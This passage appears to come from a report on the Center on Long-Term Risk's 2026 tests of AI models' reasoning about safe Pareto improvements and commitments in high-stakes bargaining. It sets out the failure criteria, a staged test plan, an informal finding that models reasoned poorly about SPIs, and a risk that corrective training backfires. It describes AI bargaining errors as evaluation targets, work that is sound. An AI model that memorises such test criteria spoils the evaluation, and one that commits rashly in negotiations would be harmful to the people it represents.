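The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions initial tests of whether models are willing to make such commitments. The center's research agenda from that April set out what it wanted to test. A model fails if it endorses a commitment that unwisely rules out SPIs, even at a user's request, or doesn't suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. It also fails if it misunderstands what an SPI is, is overconfident about unsettled theory, or commits without looking for alternatives when it has the time and tools to do so.

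The plan was to start with conversations, then have models negotiate through other agents, and eventually use more realistic simulations. Researchers would also check whether giving a model reading material about SPIs improved its behavior. DiGiovanni reported informally that models at the time were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though they could help with some conceptual tasks.

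Refusing an SPI can be reasonable, because the other side may become bolder once a clash would do less damage. The tests therefore look for clear errors, such as refusing an SPI because of confused reasoning about the other side's incentives. The Center expects these errors on perhaps only a small share of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

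Correcting the errors could also backfire. A model that learns to put off commitments in general might delay adopting a surrogate goal until after it has made its demands, when the goal may no longer work.
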